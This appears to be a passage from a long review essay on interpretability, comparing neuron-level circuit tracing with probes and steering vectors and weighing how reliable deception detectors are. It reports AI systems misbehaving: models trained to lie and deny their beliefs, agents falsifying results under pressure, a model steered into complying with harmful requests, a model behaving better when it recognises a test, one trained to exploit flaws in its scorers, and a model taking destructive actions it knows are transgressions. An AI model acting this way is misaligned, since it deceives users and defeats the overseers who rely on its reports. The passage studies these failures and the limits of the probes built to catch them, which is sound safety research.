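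This is a weaker claim than that every neuron has one meaning. A neuron could contribute one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another and still pass the test, because it never contributes both at once. That may be good enough for tracing a circuit on a single prompt, since the analyst only needs to know what the neuron does on that prompt.

A labelled dataset still helps when the aim is to detect a known concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine many neurons and subtract unwanted signals, as the car probe did above. For steering, though, single neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

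The news report on Cammarata's essay cites three sceptics who doubt that the new findings change much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Chinchilla study, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

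### Readable neurons can have unreadable connections

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the connections between neurons could still be misleading. Turner and colleagues showed this in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Directions chosen at random in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/16 of their length, so a vector meant to promote one token will also slightly promote or suppress thousands of others.

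To spell "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to output "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, a connection that is useless or harmful and exists only because many connections share the same narrow channel. This connection runs directly from an input token to an output token, so mixed neurons can't be causing the interference.

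To see how much of the model consists of such connections, they replaced the MLP layer with transcoder features and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million connections, over 100 times the number of parameters. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million connections, in a model with a single layer. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections were at least slightly helpful on average, so there may be no small set that accounts for the model's performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would describe the model with fewer connections.

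These results are evidence against being able to understand a network directly from its weights, whatever units are used. They are weaker evidence against the circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because RelP traces effects on particular prompts, where most of the misleading connections are inactive or outweighed by others. For the same reason, though, each circuit describes the network's behavior only on the prompts used to find it.

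### Could researchers have done this in 2023?

The mathematics was already available. Arora and colleagues trace the idea of replacing nonlinear steps with linear ones to earlier research, including a 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues on explaining transformers. The halving rule comes from an older family of methods called layerwise relevance propagation. Bricken and colleagues were already working with the correct activations, those before the output projection, in 2023.

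A lack of computing power wouldn't have prevented neuron-level circuit analysis either. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million, and a single backward pass scores them all. Scoring them on 300 pairs of sentences of up to ten words takes roughly as much computation as running the model on 12,000 tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same model on 39,585 place names to train one set of probes. Tracing connections takes more computation, because it requires a separate backward pass for each neuron whose inputs one wants to know, but a thousand short passes would still have been practical.

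Most researchers believed that neurons were unreadable, so they seem to have had little reason to develop better ways of tracing them. Later studies often left out the comparison that would have tested this belief. Arora and colleagues point out that even Ameisen and colleagues never ran their tracing method with neurons in place of the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues reported only a simpler comparison, in which they selected neurons by how active they were.

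Interpreting the neurons would have been harder in 2023. The automatic descriptions available then covered GPT-2 XL, and most were poor. A patient researcher could still have read the top examples for 257 neurons by hand, at least for one prompt.

The models of 2023 may also have had less readable neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the multiplication in the formula for $h$, which GPT-2 and Pythia lack, may help keep a model's neurons sparse. If that is right, researchers who tried the method on their usual small models might have been disappointed, and Llama-2-70B, which has it, would have been a better choice.

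It is still unclear how well the method works on larger models, since Arora and colleagues traced whole behaviours only in models with up to 9 billion parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output. This model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, because it sends the token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

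inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models, to see how many neurons each one needs per token:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
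| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises because larger models have so many more neurons. These counts include everything a model does to predict a token, so they don't measure how large the circuit for one behaviour would be. But they suggest that circuits with a few hundred neurons will leave out more of what happens in a larger model.

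The tasks were also easy. A model far smaller than Llama 3.1 8B can match a verb to its subject, so success on that task is weak evidence about behaviours that only appear in large models, such as Chinchilla's ability to choose the right letter in multiple-choice questions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't check whether the findings hold for the leading companies' unreleased models. Llama-2-70B is available to them, though, and its weights haven't changed since July 2023, so running RelP on its neurons would show fairly directly whether researchers could have traced such circuits then.

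## Did probes and steering arrive first because less was asked of them?

Probes and steering arrived first partly because less was asked of them. Researchers usually accept a probe if it predicts the labels of examples it was not trained on, and a steering vector if it shifts the model's behaviour as intended. They expect a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal, so it may count as incomplete even if it explains a good deal, which a probe doesn't have to do.

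In the Chinchilla study, Lieberum and colleagues replaced 45 activations with those from a different question, and the model mostly gave the other question's answer. This would have been a clear success for a steering vector at 70 billion parameters in July 2023. Circuit analysis had a higher standard, and the result met it only partially because the researchers could not fully explain what the components compute.

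### Four tests for a direction

Zou and colleagues knew that prediction was not enough, and proposed four kinds of experiment for judging a direction:

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the activations, on familiar and new data | The information is present |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or weakens the activity along the direction | It affects behaviour |
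| Termination | Removes the activity and measures the drop in performance | It is necessary |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only this activity | It is sufficient |

Termination and recovery come close to what circuit researchers demand when they test for faithfulness.

Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation experiments. They added a termination experiment when they compared ways of finding a direction for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios in the chat version of Llama-2-13B. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate classifier judged which continuation was more positive. To test termination, they removed the direction from the activations and measured how much less accurately the activations distinguished the scenarios.

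Logistic regression gave the best classifier but had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Another method, Prompt Difference, did well at both classifying and steering, but removing its direction caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The model evidently had other ways of representing the same thing, which the classifying and steering tests alone would not have revealed.

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) applies the same caution in its verdicts. If researchers can recover a signal from the activations but lack good evidence that the model uses it, the verdict is "present-only". For a stronger verdict, they have to intervene while the model generates text, for instance by transferring the signal between matched inputs or dampening it. The probes for places in Llama-2-70B would probably count as present-only. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions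 have better support, because adding them changed the model's answers.

### What can a probe learn by itself?

Some of the first truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe can score well in two different ways without finding the intended concept.

The probe may have learned the task from its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check this. They gave every word a random label, which it kept in all sentences, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing the model had learned about language could explain these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorized them. They then compared the two accuracies:

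$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Small neural networks used as probes often did well on the random labels too, so their high accuracy on the real task proved little. Linear probes were more selective, which is one reason to prefer them.

Alternatively, the probe may have found something real in the model that isn't the concept the researcher had in mind. A control task with random labels can't reveal this. Detecting it requires data in which the concept and its likely substitutes don't always occur together.

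In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built such data and tested earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They first had the model answer questions as itself and as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated true from false answers fairly well. However, an instruction to play a character came before every false answer and none of the true ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put true and false answers after the same instruction.

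They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the false answer is the more likely text. In another, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

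The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe always gets the order wrong.

| Probe | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood reversed | Character's belief reversed | Obedience reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
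| The same, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou and colleagues' honesty direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most damaging result is in the last column, where the honesty direction almost always ranks the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. Honesty and obedience go together in its training data, as in most conversations with a chat model, and the direction seems to track obedience at least as strongly as honesty.

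Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts and on questions whose prompts demand the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the reversed datasets are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 for characters is more informative, because its training data contained no characters. Still, other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three reversal tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

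One could also question which statements should count as lies, such as when a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat. The researchers count any statement that contradicts what the model would say in its ordinary role as a lie. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs instead may be measuring something real, but it would not protect a user from false information.

### How often do deception probes fail?

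Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the experiment and found that the published code set the probe's threshold differently from the method described. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

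Cooney and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, then tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They told the models either to be honest or to lie, then asked them trivia questions they could answer. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This agrees with the earlier finding that truth is easier to read in larger models.

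The detectors did much worse on models trained to lie. The researchers made 13 of these from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One assumes that the user is female. It uses the feminine verb form when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its written reasoning shows that it believes the user is female.

The scores here are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

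| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. That comparison is unfair to the probes because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer suited these models. Cooney and colleagues also prompted the ordinary Qwen models to behave like the gender-guessing ones. Apollo's probe did poorly there too, so this style of lying was hard for it to detect even in models without special training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on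 the prompted models, so its weaker result on the trained models is probably due to the training.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector when deception is rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents that falsify results under pressure. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% at a threshold with a 1% rate. Suppose one case in 1,000 is deceptive and these rates still hold. Among 100,000 cases, the looser threshold would catch 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 1,998 false alarms, or about 35 for each deceptive case caught. The stricter threshold would catch 19 and raise 999 false alarms, a worse ratio of about 53 to one.

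This probe also used activations from a different model than the one running the deceptive agents. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed their transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied the probe there. The probe could detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash's activations encoded about the transcript.

All these figures depend on labels, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has good enough labels for the kind of deception that matters most. They borrow a scale from research on animals, in which a stick insect misleads predators by how it looks, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, and a probe that catches it may be useless against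 a bluff. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes.

### How reliable is steering?

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, and an average can improve while many individual answers get worse. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes work by Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering often had little effect on a given input, or had the opposite of the intended effect. How well it worked depended heavily on the behaviour, and some behaviours could not be steered at all. The vectors also worked poorly on prompts worded differently from those used to make them. Strong steering can also lower the overall quality of the text.

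Braun looked for the reason in 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B's chat version. The steering vector is the average of the differences between pairs of activations, one for an answer that shows the behaviour and one for an answer that doesn't:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$$

Steering was more reliable when the differences $d_i$ pointed in similar directions. If we rescale every $d_i$ to length one, the average cosine of the angle between the differences and $v$ equals the length of $v$. An average cosine near 1 means that one direction describes all the pairs well, while 0.2 means that the differences mostly cancel out and $v$ describes nearly every pair poorly. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along $v$. Braun concludes that steering fails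 when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly, which is a problem for the linear representation hypothesis as much as for the method.

Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. They pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. A successful vector is therefore only one of several directions that can produce a behaviour, just as a successful search for a circuit often returns only one of many that would work.

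Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, since it requires no access to a model's activations. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues found that asking the model to be more truthful didn't raise its score under standard scoring, while their contrast vectors did. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *AxBench*, a broader comparison of ways to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring hundreds of concepts into their answers. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of the steering vectors they tested. But a simple difference in means was among the best methods for detecting the same concepts.

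Steering can also change more than the researcher wants. Zou and colleagues found a direction for happiness in the chat version of Llama-2-13B. The unsteered model refused every request in a set of harmful ones, but adding happiness made it comply with all of them. Adding sadness had no such effect. Despite this unintended change, the happiness vector works by the usual standard, because the model does sound happier.

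### Do circuits meet their own standard?

The stricter standard for circuits would not explain their late arrival well if the published circuits didn't meet it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the informal criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. To test whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, for instance, they checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Circuits that researchers had built into a transformer by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained models, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, met them to varying degrees.

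A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the removed components (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). In an invented example, one head signals that the next word should be a name and another signals which name. A researcher tests a circuit that contains only the second head by replacing the activations of everything outside it. If the replacements come from a sentence with other names, they still signal that a name is due, so the circuit scores perfectly. If they are zeros, that signal disappears and the circuit fails.

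Both tests are valid, but the first measures how the model chooses between names, while the second measures how it produces a name at all. Their results can differ widely, as Seth and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

So circuits have not been much more reliable than probes, but their problems came to light sooner. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst failure of completeness in their own circuit and published it with the circuit. It took almost three years for anyone to report that the 2023 honesty direction ranks an obedient wrong answer above a disobedient right one. A higher standard delays publication, but readers learn about more of the weaknesses at the start.

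### What do laboratories use?

Two of the largest AI companies have developed probes to screen the traffic of their commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. At least three of the researchers, Kramár, Nanda and Rohin Shah, had worked on the Chinchilla circuit.

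Probes take little extra compute because Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the only added work is running the probe. The best probes made about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when prompted to classify the requests, but used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. One system combined the two, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and passing the uncertain cases to Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the compute.

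Getting there required changes to the probe. A standard linear probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens of a text:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over every token in a text, and 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each while every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, and the probe flags the request. In a text of 100,000 tokens the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest score in the text instead of the average, and these worked better on long inputs. They warn that none of their techniques does much against attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

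Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar system at Anthropic, aimed mainly at requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every conversation, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model, examines those it flags. A false alarm from the first probe only sends the conversation to the second stage, so the probe doesn't need the very low error rate that a lie detector used on its own would need. When the researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier.

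Steering vectors have had less success in products. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic planned to use methods such as steering vectors to make Claude Fable 5 less helpful for developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic announced the plan in the model's system card and dropped it within 48 hours after strong protests. People objected to the secrecy, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the steering worked.

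Steering has had a more lasting use in testing. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeating its behavioural tests on the steered model. Anthropic did this again for Claude Mythos Preview, and also used probes for emotions. Surprisingly, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering towards negative ones made them rarer, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

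The system cards also contain claims about what a model is aware of. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it knows at the time that these are transgressions. If the evidence comes from directions or features labelled "transgression", it has the same weakness as the early lie detectors, which also reacted to text that merely discussed lying. By September 2026, Anthropic was using analyses of the model's internals to help check its own tests. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) includes them in the chapter on how far to trust the assessment of the model's behaviour.

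Circuit analysis has a much smaller role. Anthropic used attribution graphs on selected transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, but people can't read the graphs fast enough to screen millions of conversations.

### Should complex systems be studied from the top down?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind representation engineering, and Laura Hiscott argued that the slow progress of circuit analysis was to be expected. Their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares language models with the weather and the human mind. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. In such systems, many weak interactions produce patterns that can be studied directly, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should study these patterns in language models.

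They also argue from size. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could fully capture what the model does, a far smaller program could presumably do the same job. A short explanation must therefore omit things, and these will be the unusual cases, where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

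Finally, they list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including the Chinchilla circuit, which took months of work and lost much of its accuracy when the format of the questions changed. They also note that Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They call the returns on such work "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to spend less on it.

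Defenders of bottom-up work answer that a probe can only find what someone has thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe this limitation, and it matters most for safety, where the worst problem may be one that nobody has anticipated. A dictionary of features, or a trace of the computation behind a strange answer, can in principle reveal something unexpected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for more of this work in April 2025 and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the MRI comparison supports their side, because a scan shows which brain regions are active but does not trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

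The evidence for the argument from size is mixed. A circuit only has to explain one behaviour, and Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. But Turner and colleagues could not reduce even a one-layer model to a manageable number of connections, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. Other evidence supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits in CodeLlama-13B were almost as accurate as the full model, yet disagreed with it on about one prompt in ten.

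They also argue that single components can't matter very much, because models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. Circuit researchers have found this robustness too, in the backup heads of GPT-2 small. But Wang and colleagues found these heads by studying components, so circuit analysis can study this kind of robustness.

The record is less one-sided than the essay suggests. Several of the disappointing methods it lists, such as maps of which pixels influence an image classifier, are not circuit analysis. The list also omits the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, published two months before the essay. The essay doesn't examine representation engineering in the same way, and a similar list of that field's disappointments would include the later tests of honesty probes.

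Those tests also support the defenders' main point. The people who built the honesty direction had not thought of obedience, so their tests couldn't reveal it. But von Klinski and colleagues discovered the problem by writing better test questions, without tracing any circuit. To show that bottom-up methods are needed, their defenders have to produce cases where those methods found something other methods would have missed.

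In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. Features from a sparse autoencoder helped, although nobody had trained them to find this goal. Searching the training data also helped, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the features contributed. The result also supports feature dictionaries more than circuits.

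Many researchers draw on both circuit analysis and probes or steering vectors. Marks and Tegmark relied on patching for their probes, as Todd and colleagues did for their steering vectors. Nanda has worked on the Chinchilla circuit, on transcoders and on the probes for Gemini. Smith and colleagues give a reason why probes might need help from research on mechanisms. Before anyone can label an example as strategic deception, they have to establish whether a simple trigger caused the behaviour or whether the model was reasoning about what someone else would believe.

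For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation, features for deception, a concept chosen in advance, suggested that the model was lying. The attribution graph showed a possible innocent explanation, which nobody could have found from the deception features alone.
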